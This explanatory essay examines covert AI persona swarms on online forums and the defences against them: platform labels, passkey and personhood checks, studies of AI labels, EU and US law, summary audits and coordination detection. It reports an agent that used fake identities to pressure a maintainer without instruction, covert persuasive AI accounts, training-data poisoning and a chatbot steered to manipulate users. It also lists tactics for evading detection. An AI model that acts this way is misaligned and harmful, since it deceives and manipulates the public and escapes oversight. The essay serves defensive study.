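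The article's larger claims are forecasts. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that one adversary could run thousands of personas, that a swarm could test millions of small variations in its messages, and that agents could stay active in a community long enough to change its language and identity. In the most extreme scenario, coordinated doubt about courts or electoral commissions makes people willing to accept a postponed election. The researchers say these harms depend on how platforms rank, pay for and moderate content. They also expect some forces to counter the swarms, such as growing scepticism towards unverified posts and a return to accountable journalism.

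### What real campaigns show

None of the real campaigns in the *Science* article clearly had all five features of a swarm. Deepfakes (realistic images, audio or video made with AI) appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, but deepfakes don't require coordinated accounts.

The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network is closer to synthetic consensus. It duplicates articles across hundreds of web domains that few people visit. Schroeder and colleagues infer that it mainly targets the software that collects text for training language models. If a model is trained on copies of the same claim from hundreds of sites, the model may later repeat it as if many sources agreed. The network's design is good evidence of an attempt to influence models, but it does not show how well the attempt worked.

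The best evidence on the effects of such campaigns predates generative AI. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency, which employed people to run fake accounts, tried to influence American Twitter users. One per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, and that relying on human staff limited how much it could post and how quickly it could improve.

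AI removes much of the labour of writing posts, but producing more posts doesn't guarantee a larger audience. If a platform shows an operator's posts mainly to users who already follow similar accounts, a thousand more posts may reach the same small group. As Tadepalli notes, most people also ignore messages from strangers. On a small forum, however, most members read the same threads, and fifteen accounts can outnumber everyone else. The low impact of a national campaign is therefore weak evidence that a town forum is safe, or that a niche community is, such as r/biohackers, where accounts have planted promotional posts.

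The Zurich experiment on r/ChangeMyView provides little evidence about false majorities because its covert accounts almost never appeared in the same thread. It did not test what would happen if ten of them agreed in a single thread.

AI agents can also use fake accounts without an operator asking them to. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent had, without instruction, used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer.

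### The proposed defences

Schroeder and colleagues want to make swarms more expensive to run and easier to discover, though they do not expect any defence to stop every swarm. Their first proposal is continuous monitoring by platforms, with public audits. The monitoring software would look for signs of coordination, such as suspiciously similar posting times, without judging whether the posts are true. Operators would adapt by imitating real grassroots movements, which are often sudden and coordinated too. Fifteen parents who agree in a group chat to post on the same evening could look much like fifteen controlled accounts.

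Users could also install an "AI shield" that labels or hides posts likely to come from a swarm. The shield could score posts partly on reports from other users, but a swarm could file false reports against its opponents. Researchers could find such weaknesses early by testing detectors on simulated swarms in artificial social networks. Stronger checks on who runs an account would also raise an operator's costs, but they could endanger dissidents and whistleblowers who need anonymity.

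The riskiest proposal is to answer swarms with openly labelled AI agents that post corrections. A government could use such agents to suppress dissent, and a flood of corrections could drown out the people the agents were meant to protect. Schroeder and colleagues would allow the agents only in verified cases of manipulation, with independent oversight and public criteria for what counts as manipulation.

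Several of the measures target money. Platforms could refuse to pay for content that swarms spread, give fake engagement less weight in rankings and publish audited figures on automated traffic. Many platforms have little reason to do this voluntarily, because fake accounts inflate the activity figures that bring in revenue. Schroeder and colleagues therefore suggest that advertising markets and app stores could exclude platforms that don't comply. They also warn that governments could use badly designed rules to punish selected platforms, and that many politicians benefit from manipulation themselves.

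For international coordination, the article proposes an AI Influence Observatory, a network of universities, non-governmental organisations and international bodies. It would set common standards of evidence, give independent researchers controlled access to data and publish verified reports of incidents. It would not impose penalties itself, but regulators could use its reports to support theirs. The article does not test any of these defences or estimate how often they would wrongly flag real people.

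An observatory could replace some speculation about swarms with a count of confirmed cases. Outsiders now depend heavily on platforms or operators to reveal what happened, as the moderators of r/ChangeMyView did.

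## Do labels and proof of personhood reveal who is speaking?

If members of the town forum could see that one operator ran all fifteen accounts backing the bus-stop move, the false majority would not mislead them. An operator can declare that an account is automated, a platform can label it, or the account holder can pass human verification, which checks that there is a person behind the account. None of these signals shows all three things members want to know: whether a person wrote a post, whether that person has other accounts in the thread, and whose interests the post serves.

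### Declarations and missing labels

When an operator declares that an account is automated, readers can usually believe it, because few people gain anything by pretending to be software. Readers can infer much less from a missing declaration, since the account could belong to a person or to an operator hiding the automation. A platform doesn't have to rely on declarations, because it can see how fast an account posts and what software connects to it, but it can only label the accounts it knows are automated.

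Suppose AI systems run 100 of a forum's 1,000 accounts, and 60 of those 100 are labelled. The other 40 are among 940 unlabelled accounts, so the chance that an unlabelled account is run by an AI system has fallen from 10 per cent to about 4. The drop comes entirely from accounts whose operators were willing to have them identified. The 40 covert accounts may even benefit if members start to treat a missing label as a sign of a real person.

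Under the programme Reddit announced on 25 March 2026, users are meant to assume that they are talking to a person unless a label indicates otherwise, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026).

### Reddit's "App" label

Reddit already labelled content from apps built with its own developer tools. From 31 March the label moved to account profiles and came in two versions, "Developer Platform App" for software built with those tools and "App" for other permitted automated accounts. The company notified accounts it had identified as automated and asked developers to register the rest. It also encouraged people to keep automated and personal activity on separate accounts, so that the label would not mislead readers about personal posts.

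Social Media Today quotes the chief executive, Steve Huffman, telling users that the label means "you're interacting with a machine, not a person". This disclosure is useful but incomplete, because readers can't learn from the word "App" who runs the account or what instructions it follows. A simple script that opens a weekly discussion thread would carry the same label as a language model that argues with members all day.

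### What the human check proves

Reddit asks an account to verify that a human runs it only if the account looks automated, for example because it posts very fast or shows unusual technical signals. Reddit's CEO, Steve Huffman, said such checks would be rare, and Reddit may restrict accounts that fail. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that the company would begin with Face ID and passkeys, which work on the user's own device.

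A passkey is a secret cryptographic key stored on a phone, computer or small security device. The website sends the device a random challenge. The owner unlocks the device with a fingerprint, face or PIN, the device signs the challenge with the key, and the website checks the signature. The fingerprint never leaves the device, and Reddit doesn't learn the owner's name. Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods* quotes Huffman's announcement, in which he concedes that a passkey offers "no proof of individuality" and shows only that "a human probably did something". One person could unlock one phone for several accounts, then hand each account back to an AI agent.

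Services that verify that a user is a unique individual would close part of this gap. Huffman's example was World ID, a service associated with OpenAI head Sam Altman that uses biometrics to check that someone is a person who has not enrolled before. Jacobs's *Reddit cracks down on bots with new labels and human verification* lists it among the tools Reddit will accept, whereas Engadget describes it as an option the company was considering. Huffman wants outside services to do the checking, so that Reddit never learns a user's identity and the service never learns what the user posts. He ranks government identity documents last on security and privacy, but some countries, including the UK and Australia, require platforms to use them.

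None of these checks concerns who wrote the text. Reddit lets people post AI-written material, although individual communities may set stricter standards. Biometric Update's *Reddit CEO weighs biometrics, passkeys for proof of personhood* reports an interview in which Huffman said he wants to know whether a human is using Reddit "regardless of the tooling".

Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026), a critique on a little-known news site, argues that the Zurich accounts on r/ChangeMyView would have passed Reddit's human verification. The argument is convincing for passkeys, because a researcher read every comment before it was posted and could have unlocked a phone whenever Reddit asked. A check that each account belonged to a different person would have been much harder to pass, since the team would have needed 34 willing people for its 34 accounts.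 The critique also wrongly suggests that Reddit caught none of the accounts, when it had removed some of them before the experiment became public.

### What has happened since March

Reddit has published several enforcement figures, for which it is the only source. At the time of the announcement, it was removing about 100,000 accounts a day. On 16 June, Huffman added that Reddit was preventing up to 23 million views of spam a day and cancelling nearly two million inauthentic votes (PPC Land, 2026).

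In July Reddit said it was using language models to look for suspicious activity, including subtle patterns of coordination, from the moment someone creates an account. According to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* (2026), its automated systems were catching roughly 25,000 posts and comments a day, and users saw 20 per cent less spam between January and March 2026 than in the previous three months. Social Media Today describes the 20 per cent as a year-on-year fall. If Engadget's dates are right, nearly all of the improvement came before the new labels and checks existed, so they can't explain it.

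Removal counts are also poor evidence of how many covert accounts remain. Reddit might remove more accounts because its software has improved or because more operators are attacking the site. The totals also combine ordinary spam with AI personas, and they don't show how many removed accounts belonged to real people or how many suspected accounts passed the human check.

Reddit now also lets users hide their posting history, which makes it harder for members to investigate accounts themselves. PPC Land reported in August 2025 that moderators had seen bot farms use the feature to avoid detection. Reddit's own software can still access the hidden history, but volunteer moderators can't use it to check whether an account that claims to be a nurse claimed to be an electrician last month. The feature also protects honest members by hindering the kind of profiling that the Zurich researchers did.

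In the autumn, Reddit announced that it would test a version of the site for logged-in users in some markets outside the United States. Business Today's *Reddit plans to restrict access for logged out users* (2026) links the plan to unauthorised data collection, falling search traffic and advertising. Logging in shows that a visitor has an account, but not that a person is using it.

Accounts are also cheap. On 2 November 2026, Novaknown found one seller offering new Reddit accounts for 9.3 cents and accounts registered in 2022 for 55.5 cents. At that price, fifteen accounts with four years of apparent history would cost about $8.30. A buyer still has to avoid detection, and sellers' claims may be false, but an account's age is clearly weak evidence that its current user opened it. Some buyers may be human. In TechSpot's *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts*, moderators describe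 companies that start popular discussions and insert mentions of a brand, hoping that AI search tools will repeat the result. A marketer who does this by hand would pass every check that an account's user is human.

### Personhood credentials, step by step

A forum can prevent one person from posing as fifteen only if it can recognise the same person when they sign up again. The obvious way is to collect everyone's name, which would end anonymity. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a way to do it without names. A personhood credential is a digital credential that lets its holder prove that they are a person without revealing which person. The process could run as follows:

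1. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials. Part of the check happens offline, for example by seeing the applicant in person or inspecting a physical document.
2. The applicant receives one credential, stored on their own device.
3. When they join a forum, the device sends a zero-knowledge proof. This is a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true, here "I hold a valid credential", while revealing nothing else.
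4. The forum receives a pseudonym that is specific to that forum. If the same person tries to join again, the same pseudonym appears and the forum refuses the second account.

The last step may seem to contradict the promise of anonymity, since the forum recognises a returning person it has never identified. One common way to achieve this uses a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse:

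P = F(s, forum)

Here s is a secret number that the device created and never shares, "forum" is the forum's name, and P is the pseudonym. The same secret and forum always give the same P, but another forum gives a P that looks unrelated, so two forums can't compare lists to find the members they share. The zero-knowledge proof shows the forum that the device calculated P from a secret the issuer had approved. The issuer must approve the secret without seeing it, because an issuer that knew the secret could calculate P itself and find out where the holder posts.

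Adler and colleagues require this privacy to hold even if issuers and forums work together. They base the scheme's security on their belief that AI systems can't pass for a person in the physical world or break strong cryptography. The credential could therefore remain useful even when nobody can tell an AI system's writing from a person's.

On the town forum, an operator with one credential could open only one account. Bans would also be harder to evade, because a banned person would come back with the same pseudonym. Reddit's passkey check offers neither protection. Both depend on limiting each person to one credential, and most of the objections arise from that limit.

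### The objections to credentials

Some people would be unable to get a credential because they have no identity documents, no suitable device or no issuing office within reach. A forum that required one would exclude them as well as bots. It might also lose people who could get a credential but don't trust it to protect their privacy. A cryptographic proof may not reassure a resident who wants to criticise the council if the council is part of the government that issues the credentials. Adler and colleagues list fair access and free expression among the four areas that a system would have to manage carefully.

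The power of issuers is another of the four. If many services required a credential, an issuer that refused one to a political opponent could shut that person out of much of online public life. Adler and colleagues suggest having several issuers, so that people can choose one they trust. This reduces each issuer's power but weakens the limit on accounts. If a forum accepts credentials from three issuers who don't coordinate, one person could open three accounts, and an operator who wanted fifteen would need five people instead of fifteen.

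Replacement credentials cause a similar difficulty. When someone loses a phone, a replacement credential with a new secret would produce a new pseudonym, which could let a banned member return. An issuer could limit how often it replaces credentials, but that would penalize people who often lose their phones.

Renting is harder to prevent. A person with a genuine credential could open an account and sell the use of it, and the forum would see a valid proof. Adler and colleagues list robustness to attack as the last of their four areas and expect malicious actors to find it difficult to obtain many credentials. That seems right for an operator who wants 10,000 accounts, since recruiting 10,000 people is slow, expensive and likely to leak. But on a small forum, an operator might need to pay only fifteen people a little money for accounts they never planned to use. A credential would still raise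 the price of an account well above $8.30, and after each ban the operator would have to replace the person as well as the account.

Finally, a verified person can paste in AI text. In the Mill Lane thread, the baker would have a valid credential, one account and a sincere interest in the outcome, even if an assistant had written every word of her comment. If ten verified residents used the same assistant, their posts might resemble each other, and their credentials wouldn't show why. Adler and colleagues also hope that credentials will help against AI agents that misrepresent whose goals they serve. Credentials may help a forum limit or exclude such agents, but they can't show who is paying a person because they are designed to hide that person's identity.

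The table compares what the different signals establish.

| Signal | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's declaration | This account is automated | Whether silent accounts are human |
| Reddit's "App" label | Reddit knows the account is automated | Who runs it, and which covert accounts Reddit has missed |
| Passkey check | A person probably unlocked a device | How many accounts that person has, and who writes the posts |
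| Personhood credential | A person holds one of a limited number of credentials | Who writes the posts, and whether the holder rents out the account |

### Does a label make a message less persuasive?

Even an accurate label might not reduce an AI system's influence. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested this with 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each participant read a message by GPT-4o supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers randomly labelled each message as written by an expert AI model, labelled it as written by a human policy expert, or left it unlabelled. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

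The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label. Messages with the AI label raised support by an estimated 0.11 points more than unlabelled ones, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96, so the data are compatible with the label removing up to about 18 per cent of the persuasive effect. Participants who saw the AI label moved 1.04 points less than those who saw the human label, but this difference could also be due to chance. The labels did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

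Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6 per cent believed it, so people hadn't simply ignored it. When Gallegos and colleagues excluded everyone who disbelieved the label they saw, the gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance. Older participants reacted more strongly, moving about three points less with the AI label than with the human one. Among participants who saw no label, 31 per cent thought an AI system had written the message and 39 per cent thought a person had, so many in this comparison group already suspected a machine.

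Other experiments have found that people respond less favourably to messages labelled as AI-written. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) cites one in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written to be significantly less persuasive than the same arguments labelled as human-written, especially when the supposed human was an expert. In another, people disliked vaccine messages from GPT-3 when they knew the source, although the messages were effective. The survey also describes work in which disclosure made an adviser seem less competent but did not change how people rated the advice or whether they meant to use it. When researchers matched messages to readers' personalities, disclosure had little or no negative effect.

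Much of this disagreement probably arises because some researchers asked people how persuasive an argument was, while others measured whether it changed their opinions. Gallegos and colleagues cite earlier evidence that ratings of political messages don't necessarily match their effects. A reader may dislike an AI author, say so in a survey, and still be persuaded by the argument. Opinion change matters most for steering, so the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues is the better guide. Its result is also consistent with the failure of warnings about biased writing assistants.

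The study by Gallegos and colleagues is a much weaker guide to a forum where many accounts invent personal histories. It used evidence-based messages on policies about which few people had firm views. Readers can weigh such arguments without caring who wrote them, and the label may have added some authority by calling the model an "expert". Gallegos and colleagues expect labels to reduce persuasion more when appeals are more personal and human-sounding. If a label had identified the supposed abuse survivor on r/ChangeMyView as a language model, readers would have had good reason to disregard the testimony.

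A label also gives readers a reason not to count an account as another supporter, but they may not act on it. In the experiments with groups of AI agents, participants knew they were talking to machines, and several agents still swayed them more than one did. The experiment by Gallegos and colleagues used single messages, so it doesn't show whether labels would weaken the influence of a false majority.

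### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest disclosure rules. Article 50 separates providers, who develop an AI system or put it on the market under their own name, from deployers, who use one. Three of its duties could affect discussions:

- Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably attentive person.
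- Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect. Tools that only assist with standard editing, or that don't substantially change what the user put in, are exempt.
- Deployers must disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

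Article 50 also makes exceptions for certain uses authorised by law in connection with crime. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, it applies from 2 August 2026.

Few ordinary forum comments fall under these duties. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, so the baker needn't declare that an assistant finished her sentence. She knows the assistant is an AI, and her neighbours read her comment without interacting with the assistant. The assistant's provider may have to mark the text, but readers wouldn't see a mark meant for software, and retyping or rewriting the text could remove it.

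A company that builds covert agents and puts them into service in the EU could be directly subject to the duty to inform people. If it instead uses someone else's tool and has an employee approve each comment, it might try to rely on the exception for reviewed text, though it would also need someone with editorial responsibility. It might not need the exception to recommend a brand of vitamins, since that might not count as informing the public on a matter of public interest.

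Article 5 of the Act goes beyond requiring disclosure and bans some manipulation. Since February 2025, it has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if the aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead people to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The invented mother on Mill Lane is deceptive, but a regulator would struggle to show that a slightly larger majority for closing a street for one hour a day was a significant harm.

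California's bot disclosure law, as enacted in 2018, is narrower. It forbids using a bot to communicate with someone in California with intent to mislead them about its artificial identity, if the purpose is to deceive them about the content to encourage a purchase or influence a vote in an election. Operators can comply by stating clearly and conspicuously that the account is a bot. The law defines a bot as an automated account whose posts are all, or substantially all, not the result of a person's actions, and it covers only platforms with at least ten million monthly visitors from the United States. An informal poll on the town forum is neither a sale nor an election. The Zurich accounts weren't selling anything or seeking votes either, and the researchers approved each comment.

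Gallegos and colleagues point to two bills introduced in the US Congress in 2023 that would require AI labels more generally. Their results weaken the case for such a law as a defence against persuasion, although people may still have a right to know whether AI wrote what they are reading.

### What AI developers forbid

Developers' terms can cover conduct that these laws miss. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 3.1, one of the models behind the Zurich comments, forbids users from representing its output as human-generated, and OpenAI's general terms of use at the time had a similar rule. Both rules apply whether or not the text sells something, concerns an election or causes significant harm. On their plain wording, they would prohibit the comment from the invented trauma counsellor even if every argument in it were sound.

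These rules are contracts between a developer and its customer, so the members who read the comment can't enforce them. A company that runs a model on its own servers can see the prompts and the replies, but not necessarily where a customer posts the text or under what name. Customers can also lie, as the Zurich team did when it told a model that Reddit users had consented. Anyone can download Meta's Llama 3.1 and run it on their own computer, where Meta can't see the prompts or the replies.

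## How can the influence itself be made visible?

Residents can see from the label that the Mill Lane facilitator is an AI system, but not which way it steers the discussion. A single lopsided summary could be an accident. To find out whether the system consistently favors one side, people can read its instructions, compare its summaries with others, compare discussions with and without it, or look for patterns in how accounts behave.

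### Publishing the instructions and the drafts

The operator of an open system can publish a record of how it works. For the facilitator, the record would include the operator's name, the exact version of the model, the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before any comments), and the drafts the software rejected.

*Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) reports that most companies keep their system prompts secret and that some instruct the model not to reveal them. Secrecy can protect a company's methods and make it harder for users to get around safety rules, but the 109 people surveyed for the paper overwhelmingly wanted to know about the prompts. The case for secrecy is weaker for a town's facilitator, though publishing its rules makes them easier to exploit. If everyone knows that it orders points by the number of people who made them, an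 operator with nine accounts knows to post the same point from all nine to move it to the top.

A published prompt can go out of date within days. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, publishes prompts for its Grok model. On 9 July 2025 it deleted an instruction telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. It added a similar one on 12 July, and on 15 July it told Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. A useful record therefore needs dated versions of the prompt, and each summary needs a note of which version produced it.

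Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong built the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform to run spoken group discussions without a human moderator. In *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026), they provide this kind of history by listing the major software revisions, so that researchers can work out which version each group used. The platform also logs the private messages that encourage quiet participants to speak. Some of these messages suggest an argument that the group has barely discussed. The other members never see them, so without the log nobody could check whether the software suggests arguments for one side more often.

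Outsiders can check how the software chooses which summary to publish if they can see the drafts it rejected. Suppose it writes eight summaries of each thread and publishes one, and that over 100 threads, half of all the drafts mention the main objection to the proposal. If the software ignored objections when choosing, about 40 to 60 of the published summaries would mention one. If only 10 do, the selection step is removing objections that the model included in its drafts.

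An operator could publish a false prompt, but an auditor could check it by running the same model on old threads with the published prompt. If the new summaries consistently differ from the ones the forum received, the published record is incomplete. The auditor can't run this test once the developer withdraws that version of the model.

Even a complete and honest record of a facilitator's instructions can fail to reveal its influence. In the charity experiments by Parisi and colleagues, facilitators with neutral instructions still seemed to shift money. The model's developer may also have added instructions that take priority over the forum's prompt, and the forum usually can't read those. Neumann and colleagues asked people what they wanted to know about prompts, but did not test whether reading one makes people harder to sway.

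### Comparing summaries of the same thread

Anyone with a copy of a thread can check its summary without the operator's help. They can ask several models to summarise the same comments, compare the results and list the comments each summary leaves out.

Making that list is harder than it sounds, because a summary can use a speaker's words and still attribute them to someone else. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, developed a check for this using 1,242 speeches from 50 debates in the European Parliament. It has three steps:

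1. A language model summarises the whole debate.
2. A different model reads only the summary and reconstructs what a named speaker contributed.
3. Software scores how close the reconstruction is to the original speech.

If the summary omits a speaker, the second model has nothing to reconstruct and the score is close to zero. The check also penalises mix-ups that ordinary measures largely miss. Swapping two speakers' positions in a toy debate about spending money on doughnuts lowered the speaker-by-speaker score from 0.77 to 0.50, but a standard whole-text score only from 0.79 to 0.72. Three people reviewed reconstructions for 30 speakers and judged 96 per cent of them accurate.

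How well the summaries covered a speaker depended on when they spoke in the debate. Two Claude models covered early speakers best, while two smaller models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, favoured late speakers and often left out those in the middle entirely. GPT-5 showed the least bias. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not fix this bias. Cunningham and colleagues had more success when they summarised each speech separately, grouped the issues, positions, arguments and proposals, and only then combined them into one text.

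These results seem to conflict with those of Zhu and colleagues, who found no meaningful effect of order in their summaries of public opinions. The material was different, since speakers in a parliamentary debate often respond to earlier speeches, whereas the survey participants wrote separately. Speakers who open or close a debate may also have more important things to say, but that can't be the whole explanation, because different models favoured opposite ends of the same debates.

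A forum can separate the effect of comment order from the effect of content by shuffling the comments. It could put the sixty Mill Lane comments in ten random orders and ask the same model to summarize each. If the delivery problem appears in the summaries only when the baker's comment is near the top, the comment's position is the cause. If it never appears, the model is leaving it out for some other reason.

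A more detailed display would link each part of a summary to the comments behind it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes splitting the summary into clauses and scoring how similar each clause is to each comment. The software would then remove a comment, regenerate the summary and check what changed. A resident could ask which clauses her comment influenced, or challenge a clause that misrepresents her.

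Zaghouani's design also includes a score for what the summary erases:

Erasure = Σ s(x) × [1 − m(x)]

Here x is an objection that people have marked as important, s(x) is its weight, and m(x) is its similarity to the closest clause in the summary, where 1 is a full match. Σ means the sum over all such objections. If the baker's objection has a weight of 1 and the closest clause is "some practical concerns", with a similarity of 0.3, the objection adds 0.7 to the score. If the summary instead had a clause that mentioned early flour deliveries, the similarity might be 0.9, and the objection would add only 0.1.

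Zaghouani reports no user tests of this proposal, which also has some technical weaknesses. Software may rate "deliveries are a serious problem" and "deliveries are not a serious problem" as very similar. If three residents make the same point, removing one comment may change nothing even though the point shaped the summary. Models also word things differently each time, so one new summary isn't enough to show that removing the comment made the difference.

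Side-by-side summaries can all share the same fault. All 18 models that Zhu and colleagues tested gave minority opinions weaker coverage, so a reader might be reassured by their agreement. Links to omitted comments are a better safeguard because they let readers check the summary against the thread. Asking another model to judge the summaries isn't a reliable shortcut. When Zhu and colleagues compared ratings of summaries by ordinary language models and by people, no correlation exceeded 0.4.

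### Comparing discussions with and without the system

None of these checks shows whether the facilitator changes what people decide. To find that out, a community needs a comparison group, which is difficult because it takes many discussions.

The calculation counts groups, because people who have talked to each other don't give independent answers. Let σ (sigma) be the standard deviation of the outcome across groups, and let n be the number of groups in each arm of the experiment, with and without the system. Chance alone makes the difference between the two averages vary with a standard error of σ√(2/n). At the usual threshold, a difference counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80 per cent chance of passing that threshold, the true shift δ (delta) has to be 0.84 standard errors larger still. So δ must equal (1.96 + 0.84)σ√(2/n), which rearranges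 to:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

For a shift of 5.5 points, as in the charity study, and an assumed standard deviation of 20 points, n = 2 × 7.84 × 400/30.25, or about 207.3. The community therefore needs 208 groups in each arm, 416 in total. The table shows how much this number depends on the assumed standard deviation.

| True shift | Groups per arm if σ = 10 | If σ = 20 | If σ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
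| 10 points | 16 | 63 | 142 |
| 5.5 points | 52 | 208 | 467 |
| 3 points | 175 | 697 | 1,568 |

If the town forum has four suitable threads a month, it would need almost nine years to complete 416. The facilitator's developer would have replaced the model long before then.

A smaller trial could be worse than none if people misread it. With 20 threads in each arm, the standard error is 6.3 points, so the forum would have about a one-in-seven chance of detecting a real shift of 5.5 points. A measured difference of zero would still be compatible with a shift of 12 points in either direction. An operator could truthfully report that the trial found no effect, but residents would learn very little from that report.

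Fewer groups are needed if each one holds some discussions with the system and some without, because this removes much of the difference between groups from the comparison. With two discussions per group, 104 groups would be enough if a group's two results have a correlation of 0.5. Parisi and colleagues used this kind of design, but it works less well if what a group learns in one discussion carries over into the next.

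Small communities could also pool their results. Twenty forums with four threads a month each would reach 416 threads in just over five months, if they all used the same system, measured the same outcome and assigned threads at random within each forum. But the proposals would differ between forums. Pooled results could reveal a general push towards saying yes to proposals, but would probably miss a push towards closing streets to cars if few of the threads were about streets.

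To detect a push on one topic, an outside auditor would have to recruit hundreds of groups to discuss it, which is expensive but possible. Gelauff and colleagues recommend groups of 8 to 15 people, so 416 groups would need between about 3,300 and 6,200 participants. More than 30,000 people used their platform between 2018 and 2025. Gelauff and colleagues also describe a randomised trial in Finland that compared in-person discussion with a human moderator, video discussion with a human moderator, and discussion on the platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three formats. As with the forty-thread trial, this result is more reassuring if the trial could have detected a small difference.

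Setting up a comparison group requires the cooperation of whoever runs the system. A forum can switch off its own facilitator in half its threads, but it can't do the same with covert accounts it hasn't found.

### Patterns across accounts

Covert operators don't publish their instructions, but their accounts leave traces in their posting times, writing style and votes. Analysts usually need to examine many accounts, since one account's activity may look normal.

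On Moltbook, a Reddit-style site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, four accounts wrote 131,399 of the 405,707 comments (32.4 per cent) examined in one part of *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026). On 877 posts, at least two of the four accounts commented, with a median gap of 12 seconds between them. They typically reached new posts within about 12 minutes, compared with 2.4 hours for other commenters. This is strong evidence that somebody was coordinating the accounts.

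The wording of the four accounts' comments would not have exposed them. Each account's comments were more varied than those of a typical account on the site, which Li acknowledges is evidence against a single operator. It could also mean that one operator used many different prompts. Comments from different accounts in the group were about as similar as comments from the same account. This would be expected if all four drew on a shared supply of text, but it doesn't prove that they did.

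The 12-second gap later disappeared. Li concludes that the operators had switched to sending comments in batches less than a second apart before the accounts went quiet. This switch is less certain than the coordination. The two figures may measure different things, since the 12-second figure is the gap between different accounts on the same post and the sub-second figure seems to be the gap between any consecutive comments. Li also dates 99.8 per cent of the comments with usable timestamps to a single day, 5 February, which leaves little time for tactics to change.

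Other campaigns on the site were even more conspicuous. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) describes two spam campaigns that peaked at about 5,000 posts in one minute.

Li also used timing to distinguish agents running on their own from those being prompted by their operators. Moltbook's agents normally wake on a schedule, every four hours or more, so an unattended agent should post at regular intervals. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their average. Intervals of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2, while 1, 1, 2 and 12 hours have the same average but give about 1.2. Li treated values below 0.5 as a sign of an autonomous agent and values above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15 per cent scored below 0.5 and 55 per cent above 1. None of the six viral stories Li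 traced, including claims that the agents had become conscious, began with a clearly autonomous account.

The main check on this method was a 44-hour shutdown, but Li gives two conflicting descriptions of what happened afterward. In one, irregular agents returned first, because every agent needed its operator to log it in again. In the other, regular agents resumed before the operators returned, because they needed no manual work. The percentages of autonomous and human-influenced agents are therefore much less reliable than the finding about the four accounts. The method would also work poorly on an ordinary forum, where people post irregularly and a covert operator can add random delays, as the Zurich team did.

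The best figure on who controlled Moltbook's agents came from records rather than from the agents' behaviour. The security firm Wiz examined an unprotected database and found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. A site's owner can often look up such links between accounts, which outsiders have to infer from timestamps.

Coordinated voting is also hard for ordinary members to detect, because they usually can't see who cast each vote. Suppose a forum has held 1,000 polls and two accounts each voted in 40. If they had chosen their polls independently, they would have about 1.6 in common (40 × 40/1,000). If they have 30 in common and voted the same way in all of them, a moderator has good reason to investigate. The accounts could belong to one operator, or to two neighbours who care about the same local issues.

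Coincidences also become common when software checks every pair of accounts. A forum with 1,000 accounts has 499,500 pairs. If an unrelated pair has a one-in-10,000 chance of looking suspicious, about 50 unrelated pairs will look suspicious.

An operator who knows what moderators look for can space out the comments, use different models and keep accounts out of each other's threads. The last tactic limits the operator's influence, because accounts that never appear together can't create a false majority in one thread. But on a slow forum, fifteen accounts could post over three days without attracting attention, and looking for coordination won't reveal a single persuasive account. Shared wording can also cast suspicion on honest residents who use the same writing assistant.

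### Showing influence during a conversation

Audits usually reach people after they have made up their minds. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that shows manipulation as it happens. In the study, 488 American participants asked a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to covertly steer them towards something harmful, such as risky financial decisions. They showed the display to 238 randomly chosen participants.

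After the third reply, a notice warned these participants that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag marked each manipulative reply as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking on a reply highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic, and explained how it might affect the reader and what hidden aim it might serve. A summary counted the tactics used so far.

On a scale from 0 to 100, opinions moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without the display and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is about 8 to 16 points. Participants with the display also trusted the chatbot's intentions less and were less inclined to act on its advice.

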